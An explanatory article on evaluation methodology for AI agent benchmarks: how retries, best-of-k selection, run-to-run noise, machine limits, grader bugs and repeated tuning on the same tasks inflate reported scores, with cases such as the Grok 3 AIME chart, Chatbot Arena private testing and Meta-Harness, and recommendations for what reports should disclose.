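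Sometimes users have a reliable way to pick out a correct answer. A proof checker can verify a proof, and a programmer who wrote tests in advance can keep generating code until it passes them. In those cases pass@k is close to the success rate the user would get, though the failed attempts still take time and compute. A score that depends on choosing among attempts reflects what a user would get only if the user could make the same choice with what they have when they hand over the task. On SWE-bench, a system meets this condition if it runs the project's existing tests and picks the patch that passes, but not if it consults the benchmark's hidden tests.

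Majority voting always meets this condition, but it needs answers that a program can compare. McFadyen and colleagues decided against voting for this reason, since several of their benchmarks ask for changes to a computer environment or for structured outputs. Voting can also lower the success rate. With five votes and one competing wrong answer, it raises a 60% success rate to 68.3% but lowers a 40% rate to 31.7%.

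If the product makes several attempts itself, a score that includes them fairly represents the product. Scientific American reported in July 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 scored 38.6% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and that the Heavy version, which uses multiple agents, scored 44.4%. Customers could buy Grok 4 for $30 a month or Heavy for $300. Advertising the higher score is misleading only if it leads people to expect that score from the $30 plan.

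### Retrying with and without feedback

An agent can also submit several answers within one run. If the grader reports whether each answer is correct, the agent can keep trying until one is. On multiple-choice questions, an agent could get full marks this way by trying every option, so McFadyen and colleagues removed such questions from Humanity's Last Exam before allowing repeated submissions.

In the runs without feedback, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. The table shows how many points repeated submission added to the first answer's score, averaged over six models. Its last two columns compare one long run with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of the token limit.

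| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | One long run | Any of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this analysis McFadyen and colleagues counted any answer above the median score of 0.38 as a success.

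Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it roughly doubled the score of the first answer. Its effect on eventual success was statistically clear there and on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam the agents kept finding new right answers for 12 or 13 submissions, whereas on FrontierMath and HealthBench three submissions brought 90% of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues consider this kind of feedback realistic for code and formal proofs, but less so for open-ended expert questions, where the person asking usually has no one to confirm the answer.

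The gains without feedback, like the study's score curves, are calculated by crediting any correct submission, so they depend on the answer key. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the HealthBench results most, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The solve rate on SWE-Bench Pro didn't fall, because models that found a correct patch kept it. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose the submission could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

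Repeated submissions also give a faulty grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it has an 18.3% chance of accepting at least one of ten. But in a check against two stronger models, the grader for Humanity's Last Exam accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gains.

### One long run or many short ones

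Splitting the budget into ten runs raised the average score on every benchmark, but the gain was large only on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the agent answers a question without using tools. On the other three, the agent has to work in a computer environment, and a short run may end before it makes progress. Ten runs began to outscore a single run at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and at least 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

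The two designs had equal limits but probably used different numbers of tokens. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and all runs on HealthBench ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Ten fresh starts can keep using tokens after a single run has stopped. Some of their advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, and some from using the answer key to choose among ten sets of answers.

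Newer models gained less from parallel runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, but the comparison used only 12 problems.

### The Grok 3 chart

A well-known dispute about selection rules began in February 2025, when xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition. The post labelled the score "cons@64", short for consensus at 64, which means that the model answered each question 64 times and the most common answer counted. xAI's chart set the voted scores of its own models against a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

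| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Not shown |

With voting for xAI's models only, both of them beat o3-mini-high. With one attempt each, both lose to it.

An OpenAI employee objected to the comparison. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used." OpenAI had published a chart that mixed voted and single-attempt scores. But Data Phoenix points out that OpenAI had given the advantage to the older model, to show that o3-mini-high could beat o1 with one attempt against o1's 64. A mixed comparison is sound when the system with the handicap wins, but xAI's chart gave the advantage to the models it was promoting.

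xAI did disclose the method and the single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could work all this out. The ranking that most people took away was still wrong for equal numbers of attempts. Others in the dispute argued that even a one-attempt comparison isn't fair unless the models use similar amounts of compute, which is true, but it doesn't excuse a 64-to-1 difference in attempts.

### What to disclose about attempts

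McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, including company announcements, system cards and leaderboards. Of these, 28 didn't state how many submissions a run allowed, and 34 didn't state how many runs each task received. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both numbers for TerminalBench, with five runs per task and one submission per run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs.

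A report should state both the number of runs and the rule for turning them into a score, since five runs could produce an average, a vote or a best-of-five. Moghadasi and Ghaderi include this rule among the settings a report should state. They also warn that, without cost figures, a reader can't tell a single pass from the best of a thousand runs.

A complete report therefore states:

- how many attempts the system made at each task, and how many answers it could submit in each attempt;
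- how it chose the answer that counted, and whether that choice used anything a customer wouldn't have;
- what the agent learned about its score during the run, including from earlier attempts;
- the tokens used by all attempts, including the discarded ones.

Whatever rule the headline score uses, the report should also give the mean single-attempt score for the company's own system and every rival in the chart. For agents that change records or spend money, it should also give pass^k. Running the whole benchmark at several effort levels and publishing the highest score, as OpenAI did for Astra, is also a form of selection, so the report should state how many levels the company tried.

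## Noise, machine limits and grading errors

An agent that solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks one day may solve 56% or 64% the next, even with the same model, harness and tasks. Much of this variation comes from sampling, because a model picks each token partly at random and every later token depends on the earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes two attempts by the model Qwen3-32B at the same coding task. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

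The researchers had set the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still change the output. A temperature of 0 didn't reduce the variation between scores, and in one harness it lowered the average score of another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Besides sampling, scores can differ between runs because the provider updates a hosted model or because grading varies, especially when it involves running or timing a program. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, regraded 173 finished programs without rerunning the agents. Ten verdicts on correctness changed, seven because a numerical result was within the tolerance one time and outside it the other.

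### How much single runs vary

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from their average, was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a true 2-point improvement four times in five takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

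Scores on smaller benchmarks vary more, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If the tasks were equally unpredictable, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would correspond to 3.6 points on 89.

Newer models also vary from run to run. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the score moved much less. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs. Replacing one production harness with another changed about as many outcomes as a rerun did, so some differences between harnesses measured in single runs are probably noise.

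The instability can be concentrated in certain tasks. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration five times on 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied.

Results are much noisier when agents are tested on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

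### The standard error

Repeated runs can't show how a score depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. If an agent makes one attempt at each of n tasks and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. For an agent that solves 60% of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 89) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%. Halving its width would take four times as many tasks.

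Many leaderboards rank agents by differences much smaller than this. HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard listed single runs on 50 customer-service tasks. For a score near 50% on 50 tasks, the standard error is 7.1 points, yet the top eight places ranged only from 56% to 48%, a difference of four tasks.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. SWE-bench's tasks all come from 12 projects, so 500 of them may be less informative than 500 unrelated tasks.

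### New tasks or the same tasks

Miller also splits the uncertainty into two parts. With K runs on each task,

SE² = (V(task) + V(run) / K) / n

V(task) measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and V(run) measures how unpredictable its attempts are on a given task. Adding runs shrinks only the V(run) part.

Suppose the 89 tasks come from a pool in which the agent has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. Its average is 60%, V(task) is 0.09 and V(run) is 0.15. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

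| Runs per task | For a repeat on the same tasks | For new tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.2 |

A developer checking whether an update broke something on a fixed set of tasks needs the middle column. A buyer needs the right-hand one.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% intervals for seven current models, each run five times on 100 coding tasks. The intervals were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points for a repeat on the same tasks, and between ±3.3 and ±5.5 points for new tasks.

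A common mistake is to treat five runs on each of 99 problems as 495 independent results. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that this made the error bars about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for a repeat on the same problems.

An error bar means little unless the report states what it covers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises Terminal-Bench's paper for reporting intervals that include only run-to-run noise. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a revision that also has 89 tasks, lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% ±1.8 and Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% ±2.3 without explaining what the ranges cover. If these ranges also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, they are too narrow for a buyer to rely on.

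### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of the uncertainty cancels out, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Miller's formula for the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

where r is the correlation between the two agents' results across tasks. Suppose both agents score near 60% on 89 tasks. If r is 0, as it would be if each agent had its own set of tasks, the standard error of the difference is 7.3 points. If r is 0.5, it is 5.2. The smallest lead that would count as statistically significant then falls from about 14 points to 10. Wang suggests a rule of thumb that gives the same answer for most benchmarks: the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score.

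A paired comparison can distinguish agents whose error bars overlap. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% ±3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% ±4.3. These ranges overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so Fable's lead is probably real. Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is less certain because its interval, −1.4 to +9.7 points, includes zero.

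Pairing removes much of the effect of task difficulty. Run-to-run variation then usually accounts for most of the remaining noise, so extra runs become more useful. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from Chen and colleagues, the smallest detectable difference is 11 points for an unpaired comparison and 8 for a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many answers together lower it to between 2 and 4 points.

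Liu and Han show that a single paired comparison can still mislead. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, one harness trailed another by a statistically significant 3.4 points. When both runs were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

A paired comparison requires the result of each agent on each task, which a headline percentage doesn't provide. Companies should publish these results.

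### Machines and time limits

Coding agents install software and run programs, so their scores depend on the computers they use. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends how much processing power and memory to provide for each task. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's system killed a container (the isolated environment where an agent works) as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, whereas the leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes.

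Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from strict enforcement to no limit, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail under strict enforcement, 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

The score stayed within the noise up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it rose by almost 4 points, more than the remaining drop in errors could explain, because the extra memory let agents use approaches that had been impossible. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages. Under tight limits they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while a model that writes the mathematics itself can succeed. The gap between the strictest and most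 generous setups was 6 points. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads under 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. It says simple confidence intervals already span 1 to 2 points, and machine effects add to that. The 3-point margin is reasonable for differences between machines but too small as a general rule, because the standard error alone is 5.2 points for a single run on 89 tasks.

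Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, setting resources high enough that they don't affect the scores. It also gave every task an 8-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach.

Version 2.1 had already repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some relied on outside software that had since changed, some had too few resources, and some had tests that didn't match the instructions. Scores for 14 pairings of model and harness then changed by between −0.9 and +12.1 points. On version 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 62.9% in the Terminus 2 harness and 58% in Claude Code. On version 2.1, Claude Code was ahead, with 70.1% to 63.8%. Some of this reversal may be run-to-run noise, but comparing scores from the two versions would be unsafe in any case.

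### When the evaluation software is wrong

Extra runs don't help if the grader makes the same mistake every time. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rechecked two public leaderboards from their published records. On HAL's airline benchmark, the Generalist harness trailed Tool-Calling, a harness written for this benchmark, by 13 points across nine models and the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database.

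The grader ran only if the agent called a tool that ends the conversation or the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. The Generalist harness often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversation as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu graded the rest, the Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

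Part of that gain comes from a lenient rule. On lookup-only tasks, an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, whether or not it helped the customer. On tasks that require changing the database, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. The 13-point gap was still an error, because the same rule had already applied to Tool-Calling.

Many of HAL's cost figures were also wrong. Its logging software often recorded one model call twice, once in an outer layer and once in an inner one, and HAL added the two together. Of 134 runs, 70 were listed at exactly double the correct cost and 46 were listed at the correct cost. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 instead of $74.99. Because the error affected some agents and not others, it distorted comparisons of cost and accuracy. HAL's efficiency rankings, including those mentioned earlier for Opus 4.1, may change when it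 recalculates the costs.

Liu also found that 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records listed the grader's own actions as the agent's. In 58 of them, the agent used no tools, but the record contained the complete reference solution.

The other leaderboard belongs to τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Its maintainers let users grade old trajectories again with new software, and Liu found three different results:

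- **Banking.** The maintainers announced a correct fix and warned that scores would change. It moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- **Airline.** New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks changed models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points and reversed the order of two models. The release notes listed the changes but didn't warn that old and new scores weren't comparable.
- **Telecom.** The software misread the format of four files and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program finished normally and printed them as results.

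HAL's team confirmed all three of its errors within five weeks and added warnings to its website, though the stored scores and costs were unchanged in early November. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because many benchmarks are built the same way. That is plausible, but two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are.

Liu proposes some inexpensive checks. Evaluators should publish the share of attempts that the grader scored, count each model call once, and label every recorded action as the agent's, the user's or the grader's. They should also name the grader's version with every score and publish a before-and-after comparison whenever they regrade old results. Terminal-Bench's new version numbers meet part of this need by indicating whether old results are still valid. If the first number changes, agents must run the tasks again. If the second changes, old attempts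 need new grades, and if the third changes, old results still stand.

How unfinished attempts are treated can matter as much as a grading error. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that hit a step or output limit, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Counting those 55 as zeros could have lowered Gemini's score of 40.0% by up to about 4 points. Liu and Han graded such attempts like any others and excluded only those lost to infrastructure faults. Their approach is closer to what a user would experience.

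### What to disclose about noise and grading

- **Runs.** The number of complete runs and the score of each. For the invented agent above, this could be five runs at 55.1%, 65.2%, 60.7%, 57.3% and 61.8%, with a mean of 60%.
- **Error bars.** What they cover and how the company calculated them, such as "±3.7 points, one standard error, for new tasks of the same kind". A claim to beat a rival also needs the paired difference, its interval and the results for each task.
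- **Machines.** The processing power and memory guaranteed to each task, the level at which the system kills a container, the time limit, and the dates of the runs.
- **Grader.** The versions of the grading software and the task set, and whether the company graded any old results again.
- **Graded share.** The percentage of attempts that reached the grader, the number excluded or rerun, and the reasons. A score of 30% with 51% graded would have warned HAL's readers that something was wrong.

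## How often the system was tuned

A company's engineers have usually run a benchmark many times before the company publishes a score. They read the trajectories of failed attempts, change a prompt, a tool or the way the system splits tasks, and run the benchmark again. They keep the change if the score goes up and undo it otherwise. The announcement normally gives only the best score, so readers can't tell whether the engineers tried a few versions or hundreds.

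NVIDIA described one such tuning loop in a post about its model Nemotron 3 Ultra. LangChain, a company that makes agent software, ran the model on its own Deep Agents benchmark, searched the trajectories for where the model lost points, and adjusted the prompts, tool descriptions and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps). NVIDIA then announced that the model had the highest accuracy among open models and matched the best closed model on business tasks. NVIDIA didn't state how many versions LangChain had tried, or how the chosen version did on tasks outside the benchmark.

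Tuning can raise a score a lot. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list a case in which changes to the prompt, middleware and checks raised a fixed model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5%. A reader who sees only the 66.5% can't tell how much of the rise would carry over to other tasks.

### Three parts of a gain

A gain from tuning has three parts:

reported gain = improvement on new tasks + fit to the tuning tasks + luck

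Customers want improvement that carries over to new tasks. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that looks like this kind of improvement. Before the agent starts work, the harness runs one command and shows the model which files, programming languages and package managers the machine has. Agents typically take two to four turns to find this out themselves, and they would do so on most machines, not only on the benchmark's.

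Part of a tuned system's score can come from fit to the tuning tasks, and that part disappears when the tasks change. This can happen without cheating. An engineer who reads the failures on 89 tasks will fix the problems those tasks expose, and some of the fixes will be useless or harmful on other tasks. Part of the winning score can also be luck from run-to-run noise, which disappears when someone runs the same version again.

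Suppose a system starts at 60% on both the tasks used for tuning and a held-out set. After some weeks of tuning, one version scores 72% on the tuning tasks, and the team keeps it. In further runs, that version averages 66% on the tuning tasks and scores 63% on the held-out set. If these later runs are long enough to be accurate, 6 of the 12 points gained came from luck, 3 from fitting the tuning tasks, and 3 from improvement. Separating these parts takes only two extra measurements, but a company that already has a 72% score has little reason to make them.

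### How much luck adds

The size of the luck is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team tries N versions that are all equally good, runs each one once on the same benchmark and publishes the highest score. On average that score is too high by

SE × √(1 − r) × m(N)

Here SE is the standard error of one score, r is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, and m(N) is the average highest value among N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For example, m(20) is 1.87.

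If an agent solves about 60% of 89 tasks, its score has a standard error of 5.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 versions will on average score 5.2 × 1.87 = 9.7 points too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is 6.9 points.

| Versions tried | Excess if r = 0 | Excess if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
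| 20 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 14.3 | 10.1 |

Most of the inflation comes from the early versions. Trying five versions produces more than half the inflation of trying 20, and going from 20 to 200 increases it by less than half. A team that made "only a few" attempts can therefore still have a badly inflated score.

The errors are correlated because all versions run on the same tasks. The invented agent in the section on noise had a standard error of 4.1 points when rerun on the same tasks. If 20 versions had the same chance of success on every task, their scores would differ only by this run-to-run noise, and the excess would be 4.1 × 1.87 = 7.7 points.

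The formula also assumes that the versions are equally good and that their errors are normally distributed with equal spread. Real versions differ in quality, and if one is far better than the rest, it will win despite the noise and its score will hardly be inflated. The formula is most accurate late in tuning, when the team is choosing among small variations on a system that already works. It applies whether the team tests the versions together or one after another, because the team publishes the highest of the N scores either way.

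Running every version five times would cut the 7.7 points to 3.4, but it would take five times as many runs. The team could instead tune on single runs, then run the winner again several times and publish only the new scores, which takes less computing. This removes the luck involved in picking the winner but not the overfitting, because the team tuned on the same tasks.

The inflation matters most when a company tunes only its own system. With a correlation of 0.5, a company that tries 20 versions of its agent and runs an equally good rival once should expect a lead of 6.9 points. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warned of this asymmetry after reviewing four companies' model launches in September 2026. A new model may get the newest harness, the highest reasoning setting and an extensive search for the best configuration, while its rivals appear with older or third-party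 scores. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores if the source is clear and the test conditions are the same.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented dispute over publishing only the highest-scoring of many versions concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chat models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into an Arena Score for each model, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote against the lower-scoring model.

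*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, let companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified these by asking anonymous models who had made them. They found none from academic labs. The paper discloses that most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

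One paper used simulated votes to estimate the effect of picking the best of several versions from a family whose true scores averaged 1200. In the main text, the best of 20 versions scores about 50 points above the baseline. The paper's summary box gives about 100 points for only 10 versions, which is inconsistent with that figure. In another simulation, a weaker family with many private entries overtook a stronger family that had only one.

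LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers chose that spread arbitrarily. LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and argued that it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

The two sides were largely measuring different things. Singh and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes between evenly matched models, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 identical versions would then score about 6.3 × 2.25 = 14 points too high, close to LMArena's figure. Most of the 50 points in the simulation must therefore come from true differences between the versions. A company that picks its best version this way does get a model that voters prefer, but a competitor with a single entry had no chance to choose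 among versions.

Singh and colleagues also ran two live tests. In one, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. In the other, two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' scores don't differ meaningfully because their error bars overlap. With error bars of about 21 points, identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. The criticism still holds, because a company that may publish the higher of the two scores benefits from this kind of noise.

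As a remedy, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* made a model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after its release, if the company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. By April 2026, LMArena had shortened its name to Arena and extended the rule. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the score of any model that a company first tested anonymously is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Companies may still test several versions, and Arena still shares the results of unreleased models only with their makers. Singh and colleagues had wanted a published limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

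New votes remove the effect of luck, though perhaps more slowly than LMArena suggests. If the old votes stay in the average, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 inflated ones still leaves 60% of the inflation. New votes also don't remove the advantage a model gains by fitting voters' tastes. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the Llama 4 entry on its leaderboard was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

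Agent benchmarks are worse off than Arena in one respect, because a benchmark like Terminal-Bench 2.0 has the same 89 tasks on every run, while Arena's visitors bring new prompts every day.

### Tuning budgets and protected test sets

Machine learning researchers worked on these problems long before agents became common. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that papers report the expected best score as a function of how many configurations a team tries. Suppose a team has tried N configurations. Sort their scores from lowest, v(1), to highest, v(N). The expected best of n random tries is then

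sum over i of v(i) × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The bracket is the chance that the i-th score is the highest of the n. If five configurations scored 50, 55, 60, 62 and 70, the best score would average 59.4 after one random try, 63.2 after two and 67.2 after five. The average after five tries is below 70 because random tries can pick the same configuration more than once. The curve shows what a reader with a smaller budget should expect. In one of the paper's examples, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a simple statistical method beat a neural network at budgets below about ten tries and lost at larger ones.

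The formula suits a random search over settings. In an agent's tuning loop, each version builds on earlier ones, so a plot of the best score after each iteration is a better fit. If the scores come from the tuning tasks, either curve still partly reflects luck and overfitting to those particular tasks.

Two other proposals protect the test set itself. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competitions in which contestants submit many times and see a score each time. On a yes-or-no task, a contestant can submit random answers, keep the submissions that scored above 50% and combine them by majority vote. The combined answers score well above 50% on the leaderboard but reflect no knowledge of the subject. The Ladder prevents this by showing a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score, so contestants learn nothing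 from small lucky gains.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that lets an analyst query a hidden data set. For each query, the program calculates the answer on both the analyst's training data and the hidden data. If the two nearly agree, it returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden answer with random noise added and counts it against a fixed limit on such answers. In a demonstration on random labels, where no method can truly exceed 50% accuracy, ordinary reuse of a hidden set produced a classifier that seemed about 63% accurate. When the program controlled access to the hidden set, the estimate stayed near 50%.

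Neither method works well on a typical agent benchmark, because the mathematical guarantees require far more data. Blum and Hardt's error bound is roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test cases, ignoring constant factors. For 20 submissions on 89 tasks, the bound is about 44 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

A team can reject a new version unless its lead over the old one, compared task by task, is larger than the noise. It can also check its score on the held-out tasks rarely, ideally only once, at the end. If the team resumes tuning after a disappointing score, those tasks have begun to guide the tuning and are no longer fully held out.

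### When an agent does the tuning

Since 2025, researchers have had agents run the tuning loop, which makes hundreds of iterations practical and gives outsiders a record of the search.

In Meta-Harness, a coding agent reads the code, scores and trajectories of all earlier harnesses and writes new ones, which a program then tests. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system, AHE. Its editing agent must predict which tasks each change will fix and which it may break, and the system undoes changes that fail in the next round. The agent foresaw about half of the tasks its changes fixed but only 11% of those they broke, so rerunning only the tasks a change was meant to fix would miss most of the harm. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025),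 a coding agent rewrites its own code, and the system keeps an archive of versions that later ones can build on.

| Search | Tasks that guided it | Tasks behind the final score | Size of the search | Score before or rival's score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, text classification | Examples from three data sets | Held-out examples from the same sets | 40 harnesses | 40.9% | 48.6% |
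| Meta-Harness, mathematics | 250 problems | 200 new problems | 109 harnesses | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| Meta-Harness, coding | 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks | The same 89 | 10 iterations | 74.7% | 76.4% |
| AHE | 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks | The same 89 | 10 rounds, about 32 hours | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Up to 200 tasks | The same tasks | 80 iterations, about two weeks and $22,000 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
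| DGM, Polyglot | 50 coding exercises | All 225, including the 50 | 80 iterations | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The first two rows are the most trustworthy, because the final tasks played no part in the search. In text classification, the best harness reached 56.7% on the search examples, while the selected harness scored 48.6% on the held-out ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the 8-point drop may not come entirely from luck and fitting to the search examples, but reporting only the search score would have misled readers. Lee and colleagues also gave the same number of tries to a method that sampled new harnesses without learning from the old ones. Its best harness reached 44.2% on the search examples, 12.5 points below the best from the search, which is good evidence that the search did more than pick a lucky version.

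The mathematics harness finds solved problems similar to the current one and shows them to the model. Lee and colleagues describe the five test models as held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. This didn't inflate the result, since GPT-OSS-20B gained only 3.0 points, while the other four gained about 5.1 on average. The harness beat a standard keyword search by only 1.3 points, so most of the gain comes from retrieving examples rather than from the harness's search method.

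For Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues disclose that the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. They call this standard practice and argue that splitting such a small, expensive benchmark would leave too little signal for the search. They also checked the harness, by hand and with a program, for text copied from particular tasks. This check can catch memorised answers, but it can miss a rule that looks general and happens to help only on these tasks. The final harness scored 1.7 points higher than the better of the two harnesses the search started from, a difference of one or two tasks.

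The DGM's Polyglot result shows more directly how tuning can inflate a measured gain. On the 50 exercises that guided the search, the agent rose from 14% to 38%. If it did equally well on those 50 in the full test, it solved about 29% of the other 175 exercises, up from about 14%. On that assumption, its score on the other exercises still roughly doubled, but the gain was around 14 points instead of 24.

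### Did AHE's gains transfer?

Taken alone, AHE's 7.3-point gain, from 69.7% to 77.0%, is weak evidence of improvement, though other papers cite it to show how much a harness matters. With two runs per task, the gain means 137 successes in 178 attempts instead of 124. If the run-to-run noise is similar to that of the invented agent above, each score has a standard error of 2.9 points when the same tasks are rerun. The best of ten equally good versions would then score about 4.5 points too high, and the starting score could easily be off by 3 points.

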